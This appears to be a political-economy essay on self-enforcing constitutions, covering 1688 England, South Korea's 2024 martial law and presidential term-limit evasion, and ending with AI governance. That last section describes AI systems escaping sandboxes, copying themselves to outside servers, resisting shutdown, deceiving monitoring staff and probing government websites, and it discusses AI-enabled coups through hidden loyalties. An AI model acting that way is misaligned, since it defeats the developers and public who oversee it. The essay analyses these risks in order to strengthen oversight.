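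By Weingast's own account, slaveholders complied with the constitution because it protected slavery, so it is also misleading to treat slavery as an exception to an otherwise self-enforcing constitution. Without those protections, the South might never have joined, or might have left much sooner.

### Protecting minorities that could revolt

A constitution that protects everyone able to overturn it will sometimes have to stop elected majorities from getting what they want. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, argue that such rules have helped many countries leave dictatorship behind. For example, an outgoing elite may accept elections if it receives extra seats in the legislature or if an upper chamber can block laws that would ruin it. Since most democratic constitutions fail within a few decades, accepting some unfairness may be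 better than losing democracy.

Each side must still be able to punish the other for breaking the bargain. If only the old elite can punish, it can take its extra seats and then ignore an election result it dislikes. Grossman (2003), in *Distributional Disputes and Civil Conflict*, similarly finds that a self-enforcing constitution is easier to design when neither social class has a big advantage in a civil conflict.

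Alberts and colleagues apply this reasoning to Chile, where the military dictator Augusto Pinochet left power in 1990 under a constitution that protected his supporters. In their account, these protections helped persuade Pinochet to leave and encouraged both left and right to act moderately. As the two sides came to trust each other and a coup became less likely, Chileans were able to reform the protections.

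In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) generalize the argument. The more closely a government responds to the majority, the more it can harm the minority, and the more reason a powerful minority has to overthrow it. They conclude that people who favour majority rule should accept some limits on it, because a constitution that soon collapses benefits nobody.

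This gives groups an incentive to remain a threat, because a minority that gives up its weapons may lose its claim to special protection, while one that keeps threatening a coup can demand more. The outgoing elite may also write the rules itself. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* documents how authoritarian regimes often design the democratic institutions that replace them, shielding the old elite from the law and giving it unfair political and economic advantages.

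In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) accept that democracies need to protect minority rights, and that special protections for powerful minorities may have helped some countries become democratic. But they argue that the healthiest democracies today empower majorities, and that outdated limits on majority rule can distort political competition and make people doubt that the system is legitimate.

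Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, argue that such limits can make a democracy less stable as well as less fair. They distinguish rules that restrict whoever governs, such as judicial review, from rules that help particular groups win elections. In terms of Przeworski's model, the first kind can lower the winner's share, x, which makes defeat easier for any party to accept. The second kind changes each party's chance of winning, so it may give one party a reason to comply by taking that reason away from another.

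They think a rule that consistently favours one party helps stability only if that party could otherwise seize power by force. That may have been the case in Chile, but they doubt that either major party in the United States could do so today, even after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A party that can't win by force may still use its advantage to take control of other institutions.

Their main example is the US Senate, where about half the population has long had only a fifth of the seats. This mattered less to the parties when both had strong support in small states. Rural voters have since moved towards the Republicans and urban voters towards the Democrats, so the rule now gives Republicans an advantage. It can also help them in presidential elections and in the appointment of judges, whom the Senate must confirm. Unlike the Chileans, Americans have almost no way to change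 the rule.

Helmke and Paine acknowledge that Republicans have not captured the Senate permanently. Control has changed hands far more often over the past four decades than in most of the early and mid-twentieth century. Democrats therefore still have reason to wait for the next election, but they need to win the national vote by an overwhelming margin just to compete for a Senate majority.

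## What happened when real constitutions were tested

This theory is hard to test against history because constitutions that last look much the same whatever makes them last. A ruler who obeys the rules may fear joint resistance, or may never have wanted to break them. When people resist and win, they may have coordinated around a written limit, or the ruler may just have been weak. The most useful evidence shows what people expected of each other when they acted, or comes from comparing rules that differ in how easily people can defend them together.

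### England in 1688

Weingast used the English revolution of 1688 to illustrate his model. The Whigs had tried to keep James, a Catholic, from inheriting the throne, while the Tories defended both his right to it and the Church of England. After the Whigs failed in 1681, James's brother Charles II took power from them and shared it with the Tories, who went along with this. He withdrew the charters of many towns that elected Whigs and issued new ones that put Tories in control. When James became king in 1685, his first parliament had fewer than sixty Whigs among its 513 members, and it gave him a generous income for life.

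James then turned on the Tories. He greatly enlarged the army and gave commissions to Catholics, whom the law barred from office. He dismissed judges who would not support him, and in 1686 the remaining ones upheld his power to exempt individuals from the law. The next year he suspended the laws against Catholics and Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) altogether. His agents asked local officials whether they would support repealing those laws. Many of the Tories who refused lost their posts, and he replaced them with Dissenters and former Whigs.

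James was trying to recruit new beneficiaries who had just seen how he treated the old ones. In a 1687 pamphlet, the politician Lord Halifax warned Dissenters that they were "to be hugged now" only to be "the better squeezed at another time". As in the repeated game, their decision depended largely on how likely they thought a later betrayal was, and Halifax was trying to raise their estimate. Some of them accepted James's offer anyway.

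In May 1688 James ordered the clergy to read his suspension of the laws aloud in church. Seven bishops petitioned against the order, and he prosecuted them for seditious libel. When a jury acquitted them on 30 June, crowds celebrated in London and soldiers cheered in the king's camp. The same day, seven prominent men from both parties signed a letter inviting James's son-in-law, William of Orange, to bring an army from the Netherlands. They assured him that nineteen people in twenty wanted a change and that many of James's officers were discontented. William landed in November with about 15,000 men. James had more, but several of his senior officers changed sides, and by the end of December he had fled to France.

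In February 1689, Parliament's leaders had the Declaration of Rights read to William and his wife Mary before offering them the throne. It listed James's offences and declared it illegal for a king to suspend laws, raise money or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Weingast argues that this gave Whigs and Tories an agreed list of breaches, which they had lacked while they disagreed about the king's duties. A later king who collected an unauthorised tax would alarm both parties at once. Other clauses were much vaguer. The Declaration required Parliament to meet "frequently", which was not defined as at least once every three years until an act of 1694.

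The historian Jonathan Israel and others put more weight on the Dutch invasion. William had his own reasons to invade, since he wanted England on his side against France, and he had begun planning before the letter of invitation arrived. His troops held London while English politicians settled the terms. Without those troops, James's opponents might have agreed in private for years without acting. But William had asked for the invitation, presumably because he wanted some evidence that the English would not unite against him.

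In *1688* (2009), the historian Steve Pincus credits economic change. He argues that the growth of trade had produced a large group who wanted a state that would promote manufacturing and finance, and that they were fighting James's equally modern plan for a centralised Catholic monarchy. Pincus and the economist James Robinson later argued in *What Really Happened during the Glorious Revolution?* (2011) that the Declaration contained little new. On their account, kings behaved differently afterwards because power had moved to Parliament, and within Parliament to the Whigs. David Stasavage's *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) is consistent with this. He found that the government could borrow more cheaply when the Whigs, who included many of its creditors, were in control.

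The events of the 1680s support the part of the theory about dividing opponents. The Tories accepted the attack on the Whigs, but joined the Whigs once James attacked the Tories too. This is the easy case in Weingast's game, where the ruler takes from both groups. The Tories were defending themselves, so their resistance doesn't show that a group benefiting from a ruler's abuses would give up those benefits to protect the victims. Later kings' obedience is consistent with the idea that the Declaration coordinated resistance, but they would also have obeyed if Parliament had simply become too strong to defy.

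### South Korea in December 2024

We know much more about what people in Seoul were thinking on the night of 3 December 2024. At about 10.27 pm, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. South Korea's constitution allows a president to do this only in a war or a comparable emergency, and requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it. The Assembly has 300 members, so its leaders needed to get 151 of them into the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

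Within about half an hour, the leader of Yoon's party publicly called the declaration wrong and promised to stop it. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, broadcast live from his car, asking citizens to come to the Assembly. A military decree that took effect at 11 pm banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. After police closed the gates, many lawmakers, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed the fence.

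Helicopters carrying special forces landed shortly before midnight. At around 12.30 am, soldiers broke windows to get into the main building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 am, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it at about 4.30 am.

Several people had meanwhile disobeyed orders. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, but that he did not. Yoon has denied giving this order. The deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he refused to help find politicians on an arrest list, and a colonel from the unit that defends the capital testified that he told reinforcements to stop before they reached the Assembly. Other soldiers and police obeyed slowly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in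 April 2025, it said that their passivity and the citizens' resistance had made the quick vote possible.

The night met nearly all of the theory's conditions. Anyone could see that the country was not at war, and a televised announcement made the breach common knowledge. The 151-vote rule also created a coordination problem, because a lawmaker who climbed the fence without enough others would have risked arrest for nothing. Lee's broadcast helped lawmakers expect that others would come.

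But the lawmakers also had personal reasons to resist. The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026) reports that the trial court found the deployment was an attempt to paralyse parliament and arrest key politicians. Opposition members were the victims, and they supplied 172 of the 190 votes, enough to win without the other 18.

Yoon's party is a better test of whether beneficiaries will resist, and the result was mixed. Eighteen of its 108 members voted against martial law that night. Impeaching him took 200 votes, and the opposition had only 192, so it needed at least eight from his party. On 7 December nearly all of Yoon's party walked out, and the motion failed because only 195 members took part. A week later, after large protests, it passed with 204 votes. At least twelve members of his party must have supported it, but 85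 lawmakers voted against.

The officers' motives are harder to judge. They may have thought the orders were illegal, or they may have expected the attempt to fail and wanted to avoid being on the losing side. They also knew that two former presidents had gone to prison in the 1990s for a 1979 coup and its violent aftermath. In 1980, South Korea's constitution already let the legislature demand an end to martial law. That May, lawmakers were preparing to meet and do so when the army extended martial law and blocked the building. The rule was similar both times, so it alone cannot explain the different result. Expectations had changed, but so had the army, the press and the likely punishment.

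I would count the night as good evidence that coordination can defeat a breach.

It is weaker evidence for the theory's main claim, that a ruler who expects this will not try, because Yoon tried despite a clear rule and a hostile majority.

He may also have tried beforehand to make it less clear whether martial law was justified. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his prison sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones over Pyongyang two months before the declaration. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), prosecutors accused him of trying to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. If North Korea had retaliated, lawmakers and officers would have had to decide whether the emergency was real, and they might well have disagreed.

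The courts have punished Yoon heavily in other cases too. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, imposed partly because he used presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Prosecutors want the death penalty in the insurrection case, and the appeal ruling is due on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes 2026, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*). These sentences make a failed attempt look worse to the next president, whatever caused this one to fail.

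### Presidents who try to stay

Attempted coups are rare in democracies, but presidents regularly reach the end of their terms. A term limit is also about as clear a rule as a constitution can contain, since anyone can count how many terms a president has served. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final term was due to end between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached that point tried to stay in office, and outside the strongest democracies about half did.

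They made 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. The table groups these by the main method.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president hoped to control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the limit. China fits this pattern, although Versteeg and her co-authors leave it out of the count because Xi Jinping's term had not yet ended. Its government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech and has never amended that guarantee. But when Xi wanted more than ten years in office, the government changed the text first. This supports the argument about bright lines, because the same government treated a vague rule and a clear one differently.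 It also shows that a clear rule may achieve little where nobody can organise to defend it.

Fifteen attempts to amend the constitution failed, twelve of them because of resistance. The president backed down quickly in four of those twelve cases and pressed on in the other eight, often harassing his opponents. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had a majority in Congress and had also won over two opposition leaders who wanted to run again themselves. After the Senate approved his amendment, another party called people into the streets, journalists and the Catholic Church joined the opposition, and protesters set fire to the part of the Congress building where the Senate met. Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop that he was giving up the attempt.

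Cartes had paid some of his opponents to accept the change, as the ruler does in the divide-and-rule game, but not enough of them. Versteeg and colleagues, citing Weingast, think amendments fail so often because a public vote on the president's future gives scattered opponents something to unite around. They use Kuran's work on hidden discontent to explain why presidents misjudge the risk.

The other methods seem to support this. Presidents who used a court, a new constitution or a delayed election succeeded in 13 out of 14 attempts. Some of these methods give opponents a less obvious moment to act. But a president who can get a friendly ruling or a new constitution may already have weakened the opposition, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from visibility. Controlling a successor is a separate problem. Presidents who tried it failed four times out of six, perhaps because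 a successor with the powers of the presidency no longer needs the person who gave them to him.

There is also a little evidence of deterrence, which should be the most important effect of term limits. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay in office but never tried because he knew he would fail. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba dropped his amendment the day before it was due to go to parliament, once he saw that it might lose. Counting attempts will make term limits look weaker than they are, because we cannot count the presidents who reasoned as Rawlings did but never said so.

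Courts helped much less than one might expect. They stopped only one attempt by themselves, in Colombia in 2010, and they assisted in about 30 per cent of the successful ones. More recently, lawyers have argued that term limits violate a president's human rights. *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) describes the use of this argument in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua. It is a good way to attack a bright-line rule because lawyers can dispute whether the limit should apply without disputing how many terms it allows.

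The problem has continued since 2018. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, find at least 36 countries whose current head of state changed the rules on term limits or benefited from such a change. Over 85 per cent of the presidents seeking to stay in office govern countries rated Not Free by Freedom House, which employs Grothe and Vaughan. In Senegal, by contrast, President Macky Sall tried to postpone the February 2024 election, but the Constitutional Council ruled against him, civil society protested, and the country voted in March.

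Punishing a president who breaks term limits does not necessarily restore them. In Guinea, Alpha Condé won a third term in 2020 after changing the constitution, and the army overthrew him the next year. Soldiers are well placed to act together against a ruler, but nobody had coordinated to restrain them. In Chad, coup leaders installed a president in 2021, and his government abolished term limits in 2025.

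Past breaches may also make the next one easier. In *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, Elkins (2021) finds that in nearly every Latin American country at least one leader since 1860 has stayed longer than the constitution allowed when he took office. Presidents often did this by replacing the constitution. The new one had no history of people defending it, which made it easier to replace in turn. Venezuela has had 24 constitutions, whereas Mexico has kept the same one since 1917 and no president has broken its single-term limit.

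We would expect this cycle if people obey a constitution because they expect others to, but also if some countries have always had powerful presidents and weak parties. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton, 2011) found that leaders of established democracies nearly always respect term limits, and either explanation could account for that too.

### How long constitutions last

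In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced the constitutions of every independent country except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82. They estimate that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years.

If half of all constitutions survived for 20 years and the risk of ending never changed, about 3.4 per cent would end each year and about 3 per cent would last for a century. A few constitutions would therefore become very old by luck alone. The age of the US Constitution is, on its own, rather weak evidence that its framers found a good way to make it self-enforcing.

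Elkins and colleagues start from Weingast's account of when a leader will break a constitutional limit. They add that a leader who breaks one can either change the constitution to fit what he has done or get rid of it. They found that wars and other crises shorten a constitution's life, while a legitimate adoption process and an easy amendment procedure lengthen it.

The finding about amendments fits the idea that a constitution must adapt to keep the powerful satisfied. It gives less support to the idea that constitutions help people coordinate, since a rule that changes often should be harder to rally around. It also shows a problem with using lifespan as a measure, because a constitution survives even when a president abolishes his term limit by amendment. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, mostly without becoming less authoritarian, so the replacement of a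 constitution need not mean that anyone stopped obeying it.

### Whether governments obey the text

A more direct approach compares what a constitution promises with what the government does. Jerg Gutmann, Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska and Stefan Voigt did this for 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 in *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database* (2024). They found that compliance has risen over the long run, mostly around 1990, when many dictatorships fell. Democracies comply more than dictatorships, and military dictatorships comply least. Governments also comply more where the constitution allows a leader who violates it to be dismissed.

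A dismissal rule might help because everyone then knows when and how to act, as they did under South Korea's impeachment procedure. But politicians who intend to obey a constitution also have less reason to object to such a rule when they write it. Most of the rise around 1990 could likewise come from new governments that wanted to govern differently. These patterns fit the theory but give us little reason to prefer it to these other explanations.

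In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg examined six political rights in the constitutions of 186 countries. Countries whose constitutions protected the right to form unions or political parties tended to respect those rights more in practice. They found no such relationship for rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech. Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about freedom of religion.

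Chilton and Versteeg think this is because unions, parties and churches can defend their own rights. If a government closes one church, the others have leaders, meeting places and a way to reach their members. A journalist who loses his job for criticising a minister usually has none of these. Everyone who values free speech has some interest in helping him, but each may reasonably wait for somebody else to do it.

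This is probably the best statistical evidence for coordination, because a general respect for law should help both kinds of right. But unions that win a place in the constitution may already be strong enough to protect themselves without it. Clarity also seems to matter. Elkins cites work on balanced-budget rules that found governments are most likely to follow the ones that are simple to interpret.

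### Voters who like the rule-breaker

Elections let citizens punish a politician at little risk. Their votes are secret, so he can't retaliate, and they don't have to face soldiers. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how many Americans would use their vote this way. They asked a national sample to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with different parties, policies and backgrounds. Some candidates had also supported an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges from the other side.

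These candidates lost roughly a tenth of their support on average. Voters were harsher when both candidates belonged to the same party, because they could punish one without helping the other side. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5 per cent of voters would punish the breach when doing so meant helping the other side. If 3.5 per cent of a candidate's voters switched to the opponent, anyone who started with more than about 51.8 per cent of the vote would still win.

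Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in a special election in Montana, assaulted a reporter the day before the vote. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare early votes with those cast on election day. Gianforte lost support in moderate areas but not in strongly partisan ones, and he won. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall later found that Republicans who denied the result of the 2020 presidential election did two or three percentage points worse in statewide races in 2022 than other Republicans, a difference that would rarely change the result unless the race was close.

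Svolik and his co-authors ran similar experiments in seven European countries for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023). Many voters there, particularly supporters of the far right, also tolerated undemocratic behaviour by politicians they otherwise liked.

These experiments test whether people want to punish a breach at all, which the simplest coordination models take for granted. They do not test coordination, because a person choosing between two imaginary candidates has no reason to consider what other people will do. Most supporters of the politician who commits the breach are unwilling to accept even an election loss to punish it. Telling them that everyone else is ready to resist would not help much. Lowering the stakes of elections might, since they would then give up less by letting the other party win.

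Some people who benefit from a breach may not see it as one. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan reports experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies. People tended to judge a politician's undemocratic act as more democratic when it advanced a policy they supported. They also tended to call lawful behaviour undemocratic when they disliked the policy. If the beneficiaries of a breach sincerely believe there was none, the victim can't rely on a public announcement to win their support, and each side may come to think the other is breaking the rules.

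## Humans as the enforcers against an AI that breaks the rules

In this theory, the ruler could be an AI system or a person who controls one. An AI might copy itself onto servers outside its developer's control and resist shutdown. A president or the head of an AI company might use obedient AI systems to defy a court or stay in office after losing an election. People could stop either kind of ruler by refusing to cooperate, but the two cases would require different people to withhold different things.

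| | An AI acting on its own | People using AI to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a breach | Escaping its developer's control, or deceiving the staff who monitor it | Using AI to ignore a court or an election result |
| Enforcers | Developers, data-centre operators, governments, customers | AI company staff, rival companies, officials, soldiers, citizens |
| What they can withhold | Chips, electricity, network access, payments | Labour, obedience, taxes, access to AI models |
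| Likely to notice first | The developer, outside evaluators, victims of hacking | Staff who build or run the systems |
| Who profits from looking away | The developer, and customers who depend on the AI | Anyone the new rulers pay or promote |

A safeguard against one of these dangers can make the other worse. Letting one executive stop every copy of a model with a single order makes a rogue model easier to stop, but it also gives that executive sole command of everything the model can do.

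### A developer stopping its own model

An AI system needs chips, electricity and a network connection. Its developer usually owns or rents all of these, so the developer can stop the system without anyone's help as long as it stays on the developer's servers.

In September 2026, OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed computing environment where OpenAI was training it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It was the company's second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause ended on 1 October, and a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer can act faster than any court, which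 matters because Myerson's captains could restrain a ruler only if they could act against him immediately.

The developer also has to want to stop the model, and it usually earns more than anyone else by leaving it running. OpenAI said its pause came "at a real competitive cost". Suppose a pause would cost a company $50 million. Without the pause, there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The company's expected loss from carrying on is $20 million, which is less than the cost of pausing, so it carries on. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $220 million, which is more than the cost of pausing.

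Outsiders may not know there is anything to respond to. Just before OpenAI announced the pause, it disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere online. The evaluator Transluce separately reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. When Condon wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department had found no evidence of any effect. A regulator who wanted to act would have been months late and would have had to persuade others that reposting public information was a breach.

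### What a joint pause would have needed

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff earlier that month about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly said he would rethink the pace of development if he knew his peers felt the same.

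If these remarks are sincere, the companies face a stag hunt. Suppose a company gains 40 from a pause that all its rivals join and loses 60 if any of them carries on, as in the rent strike. It should pause if it thinks the chance that they all will is above 60 per cent. If it has four rivals, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that all four do is only 41 per cent. Each would have to be about 88 per cent likely to pause before the company should join them.

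But a company may prefer to keep training while its rivals pause, because it could take their customers. The companies are then in a prisoner's dilemma, like the tenants who had to pay for their own repairs. For a joint pause, they would need a way to check who had stopped training and a penalty for those who had not. They would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, since a company whose own AI has not escaped may think that an escape at OpenAI is only OpenAI's problem.

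Many people who build these systems think such arrangements do not yet exist. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories pointed out that companies and countries face pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

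In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a lower score is better. A number is easier to defend than a phrase like "too capable", but perplexity can miss some progress. Rewarding a model for completing tasks can make it more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Constantin points out that the proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke it.

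Governments could impose a penalty, but they have a similar problem. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

### When a model gets out

If an AI copies itself to other companies' servers, its developer can no longer stop it alone. If twenty data-centre operators could each run the escaped model, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting and refusing it, the chance that all twenty do so is only 12 per cent. Subjects can overthrow a king without all of them resisting, but an escaped model can survive if a single operator takes its money or fails to notice it.

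A surviving copy is much less dangerous if it needs a lot of computing power to do serious harm. If it has to run at five or more of the twenty operators, the chance of keeping it below that number is about 96 per cent. Stopping the model from growing is therefore much easier for the operators than removing every copy. The largest models still need many expensive chips, but this protection weakens as models become cheaper to run.

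Responses that do not depend on finding every copy of the AI may be too destructive to threaten credibly. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation considered shutting down the internet worldwide and using high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics. Governments would lose a great deal by doing either, so they would hesitate unless they already faced a catastrophe.

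### Laws and company frameworks as focal points

Enforcers could use some written rules to decide when to act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

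Parts of these laws are bright-line rules. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and a regulator can tell whether a report arrived within 72 hours. Deciding whether a reportable incident happened is harder. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer will usually be the first to judge whether the risk is that much greater.

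The incident reports also create limited common knowledge, because California keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries once a year. When a company reports an escape, the state learns of it, but the company's customers and rivals may never hear of it. Secrecy is useful because a detailed report could help hackers, and companies may admit more in private. But the state could still announce that a serious breach had occurred without saying how.

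The fines are small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. But a law with weak penalties could still work, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model, if customers, investors and data-centre operators stopped dealing with a developer once it was officially found to have broken the law. They have more reason to leave if they can easily switch to another developer, and least reason if they have built their business around the one that broke the law.

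Companies also choose their own limits. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and a European code. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. If every company writes its own framework, one company's rules may forbid a risk that another's accept, and enforcers may face the same problem as the two provinces that preferred different caps on taxes.

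AiNews reported that the same version of the framework let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage for OpenAI, but it is a poor way to punish a rival. A group that deserts the other in Weingast's game loses protection it needs, while a company that drops its safeguards loses some of its advantage over OpenAI. The public then faces two risky systems.

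### Hall's case for an outside enforcer

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models covers people who misuse AI as well as AI that misbehaves. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Hall, a political economist who has worked on oversight at Meta, thinks the document is thoughtful but not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it at will. The company could even retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical.

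He compares this with the rule of Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, who abolished torture and favoured religious tolerance. Nothing bound Frederick's successors to his values. Anthropic could likewise change if it is taken over or its current leaders leave.

As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to the company's safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, and employees could trigger the same delay by petition. A company that feared falling behind could promise to accept such a board once its rivals did.

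Hall asks for outside enforcement, which a self-enforcing constitution doesn't need. Suppose Anthropic accepted the board he proposes and then released a model on day 30 of a 90-day delay. The board could go to court or to the newspapers, but it would need judges, staff or customers to take its side, and some reason to resist pressure from the company. An outside board would be useful mainly because it could tell other people that the company had broken a rule.

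A fair reply to Hall is that Anthropic's published text already does some of this. If the company trained Claude to obey its chief executive in a coup, it would have to change the text in public or rely on many employees to keep a secret. Employees who found out could point to a promise they all knew. Some companies also let outsiders examine their systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

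But an assessor who can publish a concern may not be able to delay a release, and employees may not resign over a small change in wording. Presidents have often done better by amending a constitution than by ignoring it, and Anthropic can amend its own without anyone else's vote. Hall's board would at least make it harder for Anthropic to change a rule just before doing what the rule forbade.

### Dividing the companies

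The companies may also have to resist a government together. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

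The letter accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. The signatories wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were trying to create the common knowledge that Cason and Mui's responders lacked when they could not send messages.

The open letter did not keep the companies together. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that Altman had said OpenAI would also refuse to let its models control autonomous weapons, but that he announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. He said the deal contained similar limits, so OpenAI may not have seen itself as deserting anyone. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. By then nearly a thousand people had signed the letter, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees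 sign open letter urging limits*.

Anthropic was defending its own terms of use, which is very different from resisting a coup, but the payoffs resembled those of divide and rule because Anthropic suffered for refusing and a rival gained a contract. Employees found it easier than their employers to act together, since an employee of one company loses little when another company wins a contract. Fortune (2026) reported that staff of rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although they signed it in a personal capacity. Companies take some notice of their staff because they still need them.

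### Rulers who need fewer people

AI may reduce a ruler's need for soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that losing this dependence on other people would remove one of the main historical protections against a coup. A head of state could have AI systems built to be loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later adopts. A small group might keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan and hack better than anyone who tried to stop it.

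Suppose a president needs six of ten army units to seize the capital, and each commander has a 30 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The president has about a 5 per cent chance of getting enough units. Now suppose machines that always obey replace four of the units. The president needs only two of the six remaining commanders, and the chance of getting them is about 58 per cent. Human refusal can therefore stop being much of an obstacle before the president has replaced every soldier, and an officer like the South Korean commander who did not send his men in might no longer matter.

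The example assumes that the machines always obey, but whether they do depends on how their developers train them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI for a coup and have auditors look for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems. These measures work best before the army relies on the machines, while people who object can still refuse to install them.

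People could lose their leverage without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and consumers. If AI systems supplied most of the labour, a government could raise its money from the companies that ran them and would lose less by ignoring everyone else.

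The English Crown accepted limits partly because it needed Parliament's money. If workers pay 80 per cent of a government's taxes and half of them join a tax strike, the government loses 40 per cent of its tax revenue. If they pay only 10 per cent, the same strike costs it 5 per cent, and it may prefer to wait for the strikers to give up.

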